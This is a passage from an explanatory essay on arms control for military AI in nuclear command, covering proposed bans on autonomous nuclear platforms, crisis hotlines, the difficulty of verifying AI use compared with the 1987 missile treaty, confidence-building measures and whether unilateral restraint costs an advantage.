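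Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They would extend it to every autonomous platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its nuclear drone conventional. They believe no such nuclear system is in operation yet, which makes this a good time to agree on a ban. But Russia has tested Poseidon, its uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and would have to give it up or argue that it isn't autonomous. The wider ban would also affect conventional drones that many armed forces want.

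Neither measure would control information. Both would prevent a machine from acting by itself, but a person could still act on its false report.

### Talks between rivals

Rival states have previously agreed on rules for dangerous behaviour without limiting weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea, and a 1989 agreement covered dangerous military activities more generally. Su and colleagues think similar rules could cover provocative uses of AI, such as tracking another state's submarines. They also propose adapting crisis hotlines, which could let one government ask another whether a video of its leader is genuine. Proud Prophet suggests, however, that the government asking may not believe the answer.

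American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but Saltini could not tell whether those talks would continue. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons. He wants military officials to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and how they reduce its risks.

A detailed report could also help an attacker. If a state reveals which software analyzes its satellite data, a rival learns which system to deceive. Governments could avoid much of this risk by discussing procedures instead, such as which actions they count as critical, how many people must confirm a warning and how they test operators. Such talks would be modest, but they would begin to define the terms that five governments have already accepted.

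### Verification

Nuclear arms control has depended on things that inspectors can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warhead arrangements, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted.

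AI offers nothing comparable. Inspectors could not tell from a model's internal numbers how it would behave in a crisis. Research on *interpretability*, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors would also have no easy way to confirm that the model they examined was the one in use, and its owner could replace it after they left. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than negotiators work.

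Some parts of human control are easier to observe than software. Satellites and inspectors can sometimes see whether a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles. Separate storage gives leaders more time to decide, whatever software they use. A rival can also observe exercises and learn how alert levels change. Fujimoto and Benz think *confidence-building measures* are more realistic for now than a treaty. These measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They can't prove that a government has kept software out of its launch decisions, but they could make that claim somewhat easier to believe. This matters because fear of a rival's AI can itself be dangerous.

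### Does restraint cost an advantage?

Su and colleagues expect nuclear-armed states to keep adding AI in the hope of responding at machine speed. Governments that can't check on each other have a reason to continue, because a state that stops alone may fall behind. The strength of this argument depends on what the state would give up by stopping.

The argument against acting alone is strong for conventional targeting and for tracking mobile missiles, because these abilities can win battles and a state that gave them up alone would get little in return. The argument is weak for automated launch, at least for a country with submarines that can survive an attack, and weaker still for the five conditions. An American false alarm endangers Americans whatever software China runs, so the United States would gain from knowing its own error rates even if China never measured any. It would also gain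 from keeping records, planting errors in exercises and marking AI-written reports, whatever China did, and none of these measures requires a treaty or inspectors.

Independent checks require staff and add minutes to a decision, so a commander who insists on them may strike later than an enemy who doesn't. In a conventional war, that delay could mean losing ships or aircraft. Those losses would be visible, unlike a nuclear crisis that a check prevented, so armed forces may drop the checks when they are under the most pressure.
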